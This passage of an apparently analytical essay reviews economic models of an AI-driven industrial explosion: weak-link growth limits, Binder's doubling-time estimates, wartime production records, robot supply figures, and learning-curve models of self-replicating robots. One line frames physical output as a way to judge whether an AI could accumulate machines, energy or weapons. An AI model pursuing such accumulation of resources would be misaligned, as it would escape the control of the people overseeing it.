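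The historical evidence behind these simulations is also uncertain. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the important tasks in each industry and estimate what fraction of them machines performed in each period. By these estimates, machines in private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change.

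Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the framework but forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation would come earlier than Jones allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the dispute to how seriously each side takes weak links.

### If one task in twenty still needs people

Binder responds to the weak-links argument that workers who lose their old jobs can do the tasks machines can't. He argues that if people must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

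The arithmetic is right if each unit of output always takes the same tasks in the same proportions. Suppose a product takes 20 tasks, and 20 workers do one each. If machines take over 19 of the tasks, all 20 workers can do the last one, and output can rise 20-fold.

Jones and Tonetti consider the same 5% and get a much smaller gain. Their formula, 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), gives 3.6-fold growth when σ is 0.3, but it assumes that only the original workers do the remaining tasks. An appendix to their paper has an equation for workers who move freely and are equally good at every task. With unlimited machines, it gives 20^(1/(1 − σ)), or 72-fold growth. This is 20 times the first result because 20 times as many workers do the remaining tasks. Binder's figure is lower than 72 because his fixed recipe doesn't let producers use less of the scarce labour per unit of output.

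So the claim depends on how many people can switch and on what share of workers do the remaining tasks, not on how many tasks remain. One task in 20 could easily employ a quarter of the workforce. The table assumes that everyone can switch and that the machine economy grows at 0.59 a year until it runs out of people.

| Share of workers already in the remaining tasks | Largest increase in output | Years until the limit |
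|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 1.2 |
| 25% | 4-fold | 2.3 |
| 10% | 10-fold | 3.9 |
| 5% | 20-fold | 5.1 |
| 1% | 100-fold | 7.8 |

If only half of the workforce could learn the remaining jobs, the increase in the 5% row would fall to 10-fold. The shortage of workers would be a serious problem if the jobs required years of training, as an electrician's does. Once the economy reached the limit, growth would drop to the rate at which the workforce grew and improved. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year.

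Binder adds that people would probably have found a way to automate the last tasks by the time production had grown 20-fold. He may be right, but this is a prediction about research, while the rest of his calculation assumes no new technology. His stronger point is that only tasks needed to make machines can slow the growth of machines. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may resist automation are caring for a confused dementia patient, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. A factory could copy itself without kindergarten teachers or professional athletes, but it would probably need someone to do the wiring.

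This is partly a disagreement about what to measure. Binder counts physical output and doesn't try to convert it into GDP, because machinery would become extremely cheap once machines made all of it. If the number of factories doubled every year while care and teaching still needed people, most spending would shift to those services, and GDP could grow slowly for some time. Physical output is the more useful measure for judging whether an AI could accumulate machines, energy or weapons, so low GDP forecasts are weaker evidence against that possibility than they first appear.

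### The assumption that decides the result

Economists who assume full automation also get rapid growth. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes if people are no longer needed for any task. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* suggests that partial automation could produce a short surge in growth if it happened within about ten years.

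Jones and Tonetti's starting figures are enough to estimate how fast the economy could grow, without input-output tables. They assume that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, that 5% of it wears out each year, and that the economy invests 20% of its output. Investment then adds 8% to the capital stock each year and wear removes 5%, so the stock grows by 3%. If the economy invested all its output and needed no workers, investment would add 40% a year and the stock would grow by 35%. At that rate it would double in about two years, even before any shift towards heavy industry.

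Today's economy can't do this because there would be nobody to run more factories. Binder concludes that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation will not happen. This holds for the long run, but a forecast of slow growth over the next decade or two could also mean that full automation will come late or that people will restrict it.

There is much less evidence on whether an industrial explosion will happen than on how fast steel mills and machine shops can work. Binder says that current AI is not close to replacing people in general, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. In a survey summarized by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists give the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and even in that scenario AI surpasses people at many tasks but not all. A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*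 (2026), on a forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

Binder also considers whether slow adoption or regulation could prevent it. He thinks slow adoption would delay it by only a few years, and that regulation would fail because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that did not. That incentive is real, but a country would also need advanced chips, machine tools and the AI itself to start, and a few countries now control much of the supply of each. Restrictions on those exports would be easier to enforce before the first self-sufficient robot economy existed than after it had begun to double.

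## The first doubling, starting from today's economy

Even if robots could do every job tomorrow, the US economy could not start doubling every year, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. In an economy of today's size, the machinery industry would have to double nearly four times to reach its share of the fastest-growing mix of industries. Binder estimates how long this shift would take, first with a short formula and then with a model of 71 industries.

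### A robot sector inside the old economy

Suppose investors use part of a country's output to start a new sector that robots run without human workers. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital, K, grows from two sources:

dK/dt = gK + sY.

The left side is the yearly increase in capital. On the right, gK is what the sector builds for itself at the von Neumann growth rate, and sY is what it receives from outside. Y is the yearly output of the old economy, which stays constant, and s is the share of that output that goes to the new sector. If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

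K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If it takes v units of capital to produce one unit of output a year, the sector then needs vY of capital, and solving for t gives

time to match the old economy = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s).

About 13% of US output goes into buildings, equipment and housing each year, which is a rough upper limit on s. With a g of 0.6 and a v of 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years at a 13% share. At a share of 0.1%, or $30 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy, it takes 12.5 years. Binder's rounded figures are five and twelve years.

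| Year | New sector's output relative to the old economy's, with a 13% share | With a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 17% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 72% | 0.56% |
| 6 | 257% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 870% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 2,906% | 22% |
| 12 | 9,667% | 74% |

With the smaller share, the new sector is still less than a tenth of the old economy's size after 8.6 years, but it catches up less than four years later. Outside investors would by then have supplied only 0.4% of its capital, compared with about a fifth with the larger share.

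Investing 130 times as much brings the date forward by only eight years, because outside money mainly replaces the sector's early doublings. The growth rate matters much more. If g were 0.3, the two times would rise to 6.9 and 22.7 years.

The values of g and v are not entirely consistent. If a sector needs capital worth three years of its output, it cannot grow by more than a third a year, even if it reinvests everything and nothing wears out. To grow at 0.6 a year, it can need capital worth at most 1.67 years of output. Using that value would shorten the two times to 3.6 and 11.5 years. Three years makes sense if the new sector must eventually produce the old economy's mix of goods, including housing, which takes a lot of capital.

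More seriously, the formula treats all investment as interchangeable, but money that used to pay for houses cannot buy machine tools that nobody has made yet. The formula also gives the new sector full closure from its first day. Binder needed a model with separate industries to find out how shortages of particular goods would slow the start.

### Why electricity is slow to double

The larger model has a planner who decides, at every moment, how much of each industry's capacity to use and what new equipment to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and every input has to come from what the other industries are making at the time. Consumption and foreign trade stay as they are now. As in his first calculation, production methods do not change. The model has 71 industries because finding the best path for 398 would take too long.

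In this model, machinery and basic metals double within months, construction takes somewhat longer, and utilities, which supply electricity and other energy, are the slowest of the important industries. Utilities are slow partly because they are already a large part of the economy, so they start closer to their share in the mix of industries that grows fastest, and there is less spare energy to redirect. Power stations and grids also need a lot of capital for each unit of energy they supply.

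Binder measures the size of the economy by utilities' output, since everything needs energy. These are his results with no construction lags.

| Utilities' output compared with today | Free labour, plants used as now | With robot and computing costs | With those costs and round-the-clock use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
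| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With round-the-clock use, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. Growth is faster than exponential during these years only because the mix of industries is improving. The doubling time stops shrinking at about one year, the limit set by the model's maximum growth rate of 0.71 per year. Assuming that every doubling takes as long as the first would give 7.2 years for output to reach eight times today's level, but in the model it takes 4.9.

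Paying for robots and computers adds only a few months to each date, while running plants around the clock takes almost two years off the first doubling. Staffing is therefore important in the early years. There would be almost no robots at the start, so night shifts would at first depend on finding more people while builders and machine shops were also trying to hire them.

### Construction time, saving and scrap

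Binder then adds construction lags and limits how much of its output the economy can reinvest, including in replacements for worn equipment. The table gives the years until utilities' output reaches two and four times today's level, assuming round-the-clock use in every case.

| Limit on reinvestment | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 2.4 and 3.8 | 4.1 and 6.0 | 5.6 and 7.8 |
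| 50% of output | 2.6 and 4.5 | 4.3 and 6.6 | 5.8 and 8.4 |
| 30% of output | 3.8 and 6.6 | 5.3 and 8.5 | 6.7 and over 10 |

A half-year lag delays the first doubling by more than half a year, because power stations have to wait for machinery from plants that were also late. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output does not help, because the industries that make machines are already growing as fast as they can at that point and there is nothing more to buy with the extra savings.

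If people's consumption stayed fixed while output grew, the economy would reinvest over 60% of its output by year 2 and nearly 90% by year 4. Binder doubts that any real country would hold consumption down for so long. He also finds that consumption cannot start rising immediately, because several industries have no surplus beyond what people already consume.

He thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic because it assumes that plants run around the clock from the start. If plants kept their current hours, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even with no lag and no limit on reinvestment. Investors might also hesitate before redirecting their money, and the first robot builders would still be learning. But an economy on the verge of full automation might already be making far more machinery than today's economy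 does.

Tearing down old buildings and equipment for reuse would bring the doubling forward by only a few months, even with unrealistically complete recycling. The US has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals that a robot economy would not need. But people are still using most of it, and a house contains little that would help to build a power station. Postponing purchases of durable goods such as cars and furniture would make a negligible difference, because they are less than 2% of consumption.

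### How quickly factories converted in wartime

Wartime governments have quickly converted whole industries to new products, so their records give some idea of how fast production can physically grow. In a report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) compared yearly growth in production before and after several sudden increases in demand. The last column converts their growth figures into doubling times.

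| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 time | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
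| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1 time | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the most comparable cases that a demand shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2. Planes and tanks fit that range, but rubber grew much faster and drones somewhat slower. Even the rubber industry, which had almost unlimited government money, took four years to build up from nearly nothing.

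Doubling times of 5 to 13 months for planes, tanks and rubber make Binder's result for machinery look reasonable, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast a whole economy could double. A car plant can switch to tanks because it can get steel, electricity and workers from elsewhere. If every industry tried to expand at once, they would compete for the same supplies. Governments also had powers to redirect industry that investors would not have, although Denain and Rivière note that demand for robots capable of most manual work could be much larger than any in the table.

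Tanks and planes do not build more tanks and planes, either, and production fell sharply when the orders stopped. These cases are therefore evidence about how fast outside investment (sY in the formula) can build a new sector, but not about the growth rate g once the sector has to supply itself.

Denain and Rivière estimate that a well-funded robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build. Building a new factory takes at least two years in most Western countries, but retooling an existing car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Ford needed eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles. An American robot boom would probably start in existing car plants and slow down once the suitable ones had been converted.

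### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Factories worldwide had about five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the number doubles every eight years. Companies installed about 603,000 robots that year, but the total rose by only about 420,000, which implies that nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. The federation expects annual installations to grow by about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, according to *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global* on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare.

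China installed 354,000 of the robots, or 59% of the world total, and the United States installed about 38,500, or 6%. Binder's model assumes that American industry builds all of its additional machinery, but the same transition might start sooner in China, where the suppliers already are.

Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. In its first count of humanoids, the robotics federation found only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use that year, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*. Buyers wanted many of them for generating AI training data, and carmakers testing them typically use fewer than ten. Few buyers depend on the robots for production, so rapid growth in these sales is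 weak evidence about robots that can do factory work.

Manufacturers' targets have been unreliable. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reported that Tesla planned to build 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reported that by late July 2026, Tesla had not disclosed any verified robots from its production line and was still installing the equipment. Elon Musk told analysts that everything on the robot was new and that no supply chain for it existed. This is some evidence against Binder's assumption that humanoids will soon cost about as much as cars because they use similar parts. The parts may be similar, but suppliers still have to learn to make the robot versions cheaply.

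The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers and two million cycloidal ones a year. A humanoid needs about six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so current production could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought reducers. Robots with more dexterous hands might need three times as many.

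Assembly plants would be a smaller obstacle. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. These are ordinary numbers for a large industry, and most of the jobs would not require advanced skills.

Denain and Rivière then estimate how many humanoids the world could produce per year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They leave out robots that help build other robots, which they expect to matter only after manufacturers have delivered many capable ones.

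Binder's model has 20 million robots at work around year 4, and he cites Epoch AI's range of 5 to 15 million a year as a check. That range is the number of humanoids that reducer supply could support after a demand shock, so it is more generous than the Epoch report's overall estimate. It also counts robots made per year, while Binder's figure counts robots in use. If production doubled every year, about 4 to 9 million robots would be in use after four years in the clearly achievable case, and about 14 to 29 million in the plausible case. Binder's figure fits the plausible case, but his robots are all in the United States, while Denain and Rivière's estimate is for the whole world.

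Some people forecast much faster growth. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd calculates that if production doubled annually, it would take 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. He thinks help from superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than in the past, and that production could reach a billion a year within five years. That would require tenfold growth every year. No product in the wartime table came close to this, and even at the synthetic rubber industry's pace it would take seven and a half years. Todd's forecast therefore depends heavily on how much AI can speed up construction and supply chains, for which there is no historical comparison. It also requires the initial 10,000 robots a year to be capable of the work, and most of today's humanoids are not.

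The model's averages may also hide a shortage of chips. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader argues that semiconductor production could be the main obstacle, because its supply chain is so complex and slow to expand that extra money might not speed it up. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that companies can compensate for long waits by building more capacity. But he accepts that the model may have missed a chip shortage by grouping chips into a larger industry. His reply is more convincing for ordinary chips than for the most advanced ones, which depend on a single company's machines.

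### What an observer would see first

In the early years, shortages would probably come before abundance. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Idle factories would restart, and factories might hire more people. One reader of Binder's series suggests computer memory as an example of this kind of shortage.

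An ordinary investment boom would also raise prices and fill factories, so these signs cannot show that machines have begun to reproduce. A better measure is how much of its own new equipment the automated sector builds. In the seed formula, the sector's own production overtakes outside investment when gK exceeds sY. This happens after one doubling time, or 1.16 years when g is 0.6, whatever the value of s. With outside investment at 0.1% of output, the new sector would at that point be only 0.06% of the size of the old economy, too small to show up in statistics on total output and more than 11 years from catching up.

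A short doubling time is much less informative at this stage, because even a sector that cannot reproduce doubles quickly at first if it receives the same amount of equipment every year. Its growth is only linear, like that of the lunar colony on fixed shipments. The rapid growth in humanoid production could similarly come from outside money. The test is whether growth continues once buyers and investors stop increasing their spending.

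The human hours needed to build each robot would help to measure closure, if they include hours worked at suppliers as well as at the final assembly plant. A robot factory could run with no staff and still depend on thousands of people who make gears, mine metal and repair machine tools. The number of robots in use does not measure this dependence, because a plant full of industrial arms may still need technicians on every shift. If output kept rising while total human hours stayed flat or fell, robots would be replacing the labour that limits growth today.

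A lasting rise in machine-tool orders, together with a rising share of those tools going to makers of machines and robots, would be an earlier sign of the first doubling than growth in electricity generation. By the time electricity generation had doubled, the next doubling could be little more than two years away.

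## Robots that become cheaper as more are built

Binder's economy stops speeding up once it has the right mix of industries, because its factories never change their methods. Real manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If robots build robots and each batch takes less work than the last, the doubling time can keep shrinking. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, tried to estimate how quickly it could shrink in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They present it as a rough note in which they have limited confidence.

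### Directed workers, robot factories and very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over office work before manual work, partly because companies have plenty of documents to train it on but few records of how people do physical jobs. They describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robots without human help. Finally, the machines become very small, because small machines can copy themselves faster. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could then fall to days or weeks, as they do for fruit flies and rats.

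In the first stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that the AI could watch the work and tell each person what to do next. It could also redesign whole factories and coordinate large projects. This would raise output once and would not start a compounding loop. The authors put the gain at about tenfold, from three sources:

- Guidance could make the average worker about twice as productive. In the studies they cite, the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average.
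- Better planning could make firms about three times as productive. Firms far above the average (by two standard deviations) are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as a typical one.
- Office workers who lost their jobs could double the number of manual workers.

The product is 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to 10. In the comments on its LessWrong version, a reader passes on David Manheim's objection that the first figure assumes a bell curve of ability. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, the gain could be larger.

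Other evidence suggests that tenfold is too high. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses similar data on American factories, where a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant. He attributes only a third of the differences between plants to things an AI could improve, such as management, and the rest to pricing, location and measurement error. He therefore estimates that AI would raise output from the same inputs by less than 20% in manufacturing, and he assumes 10% elsewhere. Extra workers would also need extra machines. In his first calculation, running every American machine every hour of the week made growth only 2.3 times as fast.

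### Two estimates of the first doubling

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long robots would take to double their number with today's technology. The first compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

replication time = value of the equipment and buildings ÷ value added per year.

US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital, so it would take 2.1 years to produce value equal to its capital. The note's summary table instead divides value added by capital, which gives a growth rate rather than a time. The note also prints both totals in billions, which must be a mistake, since $2.6 billion would be about one ten-thousandth of the US economy, but this does not affect the ratio.

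Strictly, 2.1 years is a replication time, not a doubling time. If every new machine started work as soon as it was finished, the growth rate g would be 0.48 a year and the doubling time would be 1.4 years. If a tenth of the machines also wore out each year, the doubling time would be 1.8 years.

The authors then adjust the doubling time of 2.1 years. The cost of the robots would lengthen it, but robots could work day and night, which the authors expect to shorten it by more. They also think that better management by AI could shorten it by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. The published accounts support a doubling time of roughly two years, and most of the further reduction rests on a judgement about AI management.

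The second estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price assumes that the robot's maker can spread the cost of a factory over ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles in T years, the economy has to build a whole new set of factories in that time, so the factory cost per robot rises by a factor of 10/T. In the worst case, where the factory accounts for the robot's entire cost, the robot breaks even when

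$240,000 × T = $100,000 × 10/T, so T = 2.04 years.

If the factory accounts for only 30% of the cost, T is about 1.3 years. These results fit the paper's range of one to two years. The paper then considers that construction costs might halve because AI would replace the engineers and managers, and again estimates about a year or less. It gives this estimate less weight than the first.

The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on large adjustments for AI management and round-the-clock work. The first estimate also doesn't independently confirm Binder's result of about 1.1 years, since Binder and a colleague suggested its method. The main text of the paper with the first estimate puts the first doubling at about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and the numbers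 of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

Both estimates also assume that the robots' owners reinvest all output. In the discussion under *The Industrial Explosion*, a co-author points out that people now reinvest only about 20% of output, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued.

### What learning curves measure

A learning curve shows how far the cost of a product falls each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. Suppose the first 1,000 robots cost $100,000 each and the cost falls by 20% with each doubling. Robots would cost $80,000 after 2,000, $64,000 after 4,000 and $51,200 after 8,000. Each additional thousand robots lowers the cost by less than the previous thousand did, but a factory that doubles its output at regular intervals takes the same time to achieve each 20% reduction.

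Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so they collected figures from other fields. The last column shows these figures as the cost reduction per doubling.

| Field | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Cost reduction per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 50% to 7% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 50% to 24% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 29% to 7% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 29% to 13% |
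| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 29% to 7% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, from the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

They conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. The range excludes computer chips as an exception, but also the slowest products in chemicals, energy and agriculture. ARK Invest did not publish its raw data.

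The rows also measure different things, since those for agriculture, chips and the whole economy count doublings of research spending rather than production. The paper uses them anyway, assuming that twice as many robots would support twice as much robot research. That assumption seems reasonable for data that robots collect while they work, but less so for inventions that need new laboratories.

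Even a slow learning curve could bring the price of a robot close to the $30,000 that Binder assumes. Companies have built fewer than 100,000 humanoids so far, and many were companions such as SoftBank's Pepper. Starting from 100,000 robots at $100,000 each, the price would reach $30,000 after about 330,000 robots if it halved every time the total number built doubled. If each halving took three doublings, the price would reach $30,000 after 3.7 million robots, and if each took five, after 41 million. Denain and Rivière's forecasts for 2030 would make the first two totals possible within a few years.

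### Why the equation reaches infinity

If a robot takes half as much machine time to build, the same stock of machines can build twice as many per year, so g doubles. Let N be the stock, and let g double every d doublings of the stock:

g = g₀ × (N/N₀)^(1/d),

where g₀ and N₀ are the starting values. The yearly increase in the stock is gN. Solving for the stock after t years gives

N = N₀ ÷ (1 − g₀t/d)^d.

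The bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = d/g₀, when the stock becomes infinite. If the stock starts out doubling yearly, g₀ is 0.693, so this happens after 1.4 years for d = 1, 4.3 years for d = 3 and 7.2 years for d = 5.

When d = 1, infinitely many doublings fit into 1.44 years. The first takes 0.72 years, less than a year because growth speeds up along the way, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. When d = 3, the first doubling takes 0.89 years and each later one takes 79% as long as the one before.

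| Year | Stock if costs never fall | d = 5 | d = 3 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.1 | 6.4 | No solution |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 35 | No solution |
| 4 | 16 | 57 | 2,296 | No solution |
| 5 | 32 | 368 | No solution | No solution |
| 6 | 64 | 7,423 | No solution | No solution |
| 7 | 128 | 44 million | No solution | No solution |

This growth is faster than exponential, and it looks even more sudden. After a year, the second, third and fourth columns are still hard to tell apart. With d = 3, the stock would grow from 100,000 robots to 230 million by year 4. In the next four months it would pass 100 trillion, the paper's estimate of how many robots sunlight could power on Earth.

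An infinite number of robots is impossible, so at least one assumption must fail before each date. The dates are therefore the latest points at which the model could still hold, not forecasts. They are proportional to the first doubling time, so if the first doubling took three years, as the appendix's "a few years" allows, they would become 4.3, 13 and 22 years.

Doubling times can shrink even without learning. In Binder's model of the first few years, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Production methods stay the same, but growth speeds up because the economy is shifting towards industries that make machines. To detect learning, an observer would need to see the machine time needed per robot keep falling after the mix of industries had settled.

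### How far the curve can stretch

Going from 100,000 to 100 trillion robots would take about 30 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar extend their learning curves over this range, starting from yearly doubling. The doubling time falls to a few days with d = 5, a few hours with d = 3, and 0.03 seconds with d = 1, which is too fast for any factory to copy itself. They base their realistic limit on the comparison with animals, and use the curves only to argue that robots could reach that limit before running out of energy.

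In the discussion under *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggests that the price of firewood probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years while production grew enormously. One of the authors agrees that costs level off as a technology nears its limits, and says that research must then find a new technology with more room to improve. The smooth curve in the equation therefore stands for a series of inventions, and nothing in the equation ensures that the next one comes in time to continue the curve.

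The same reader expects a superintelligent AI to learn more from each robot and so follow a steeper curve. The author replies that this would probably give a one-time gain. If the AI learned ten times as much from each robot, costs would quickly drop to the level otherwise reached after ten times as much production, then fall at the old rate. With d = 3, growth would be 2.2 times as fast and the infinity date would move from 4.3 years to 2.0. The reader answers that modern engineers can build a rope bridge correctly on the first attempt, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand. The author accepts that better research methods could produce much larger gains, either all at once or spread out so that the curve looks steeper.

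It is also hard to know whether production causes the savings. When production grows at a steady rate, a cost that halves every three doublings looks the same over time as one that halves every few years. If the savings come mostly from time and outside research, building robots faster won't make them cheaper much sooner. If costs halved every three years regardless of production, the stock would grow 95-fold in four years instead of 2,296-fold, and it would never become infinite.

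Even if robots and computers cost nothing, the growth rate of Binder's round-the-clock economy would rise by only about 8%. To double the growth rate, buildings, machine tools, mines and power stations would have to become cheaper too.

The parts of a robot factory whose costs fall most slowly would soon make up most of its total cost. Suppose half the cost halves with every doubling of the stock, and the other half, mostly buildings, halves every ten doublings. After ten doublings the first half has almost vanished, but the total cost is still a quarter of what it was. Growth is then four times as fast, compared with 1,024 times if the whole cost had halved with every doubling. The paper mentions this problem as a major uncertainty but does not include it in its estimates.

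### What a delay does to the infinity

The equation also assumes that robots start work as soon as their makers commit the resources. If each robot instead takes half a year to build, the robots that start work in the next six months are those begun in the last six. Their number is finite, so the stock stays finite through this half-year and, by the same reasoning, through every later one.

The table compares the two cases for d = 3. Both start with yearly doubling, and the cost of each robot depends on the stock when its construction begins.

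| Year | Stock with no lag | Stock with a half-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 35 | 13 |
| 4 | 2,296 | 46 |
| 5 | No solution | 240 |
| 6 | No solution | About 2,200 |

At year 4, the doubling time is four weeks without the lag and nearly six months with it. The lag slows growth this much because lower prices do little to shorten the wait for new machines. Growth is faster than exponential in both cases, and even with the lag, a 2,200-fold increase in six years would transform any economy.

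The infinity returns if lags keep shrinking as fast as costs. Some lags could shrink a lot, since much of the time now spent on construction goes to permits and nights when no one works. Others have physical causes. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and the most advanced chips spend about 90 days in production. He assumes that AI could make most production cycles three times as fast, in which case the chips would still take about a month.

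Mines also take a long time to build. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* writes that a new mine typically needs more than ten years of exploration and study, then 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction. One of the authors replies that robots could still double every year with a three-year lag if builders expanded the mines eightfold every three years. The economy could support this because mining is only about 1% of output, but builders would have to start mines for an economy eight times larger before that economy exists. If the growth rate keeps rising, they must also predict by how much.

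### How much existing methods could save

In the same part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder searches for production methods that would allow faster growth. He compares how American industry made 97 products in 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and has a computer choose the cheapest method for an economy in which robots do the work. Because the search uses only methods that already exist, it helps show how much of the learning curve depends on invention.

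With realistic lags, methods from 2017 alone give a growth rate of 0.68 a year. Restricting the comparison to goods countable in physical units, such as tonnes of aluminium, and removing offices and other things that only people need raises the rate to 1.12. With looser comparisons, better management and less durable equipment, the rate reaches 1.69 to 1.84.

We can therefore be reasonably confident that existing methods could make growth about 1.6 times as fast, and they might make it 2.7 times as fast. On a learning curve with d = 3, these gains correspond to about two and four doublings of the stock. The early part of such a curve is quite believable, because engineers already know how to achieve the savings. The other 25 or so doublings in the Forethought calculation would require new methods.

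Making the machines smaller is one candidate. An engineer who reads Binder's series argues that most industrial processes, though not ovens or electric motors, run N times as fast if everything is N times smaller. He calculates that a fully automatic machine shop at a fifth of normal size would double in about five weeks. The shop would make tiny goods, so some of its machines would have to build larger ones before it could supply a normal economy. The calculation supports the idea behind Davidson and Hadshar's third stage, but it depends on one person's estimates, and nobody has built such a shop.

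### When automated research outruns harder problems

Research tends to become less productive because researchers find the easy ideas first. Binder replies that this cannot stop the yearly doubling he calculates, since his calculation doesn't involve research. He is right, but his reply applies only to steady doubling, not to acceleration. He also expects his assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, because by then AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and develop new production methods.

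*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two feedback loops that could overcome the growing difficulty of research. In the technological loop, progress in one field speeds up research in others. For example, better software helps design chips, and better chips run more software. In the economic loop, new technology raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the two loops together are stronger than the rate at which ideas become harder to find.

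An illustrative example shows how the loops combine. Suppose each doubling of technology takes three times as much research as the one before.

- If the technological loop doubles the research effort each time, every doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress slows down.
- If the extra output also pays for twice as many computers and laboratories, research effort quadruples. Every doubling then takes three quarters as long as the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into four years.

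In this example, neither loop is strong enough to cause acceleration on its own, so a study that covered only one field or held research budgets fixed would wrongly rule it out.

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy based on recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches infinity within six years, so, as with the robot equation, it must stop being accurate by then. Tasks that machines cannot yet do don't change this result, as long as automation advances fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, which economists who stress weak links doubt. The trends also come from AI, one of the fastest-improving technologies ever, so the result is better evidence about software than about physical industries such as steelmaking.

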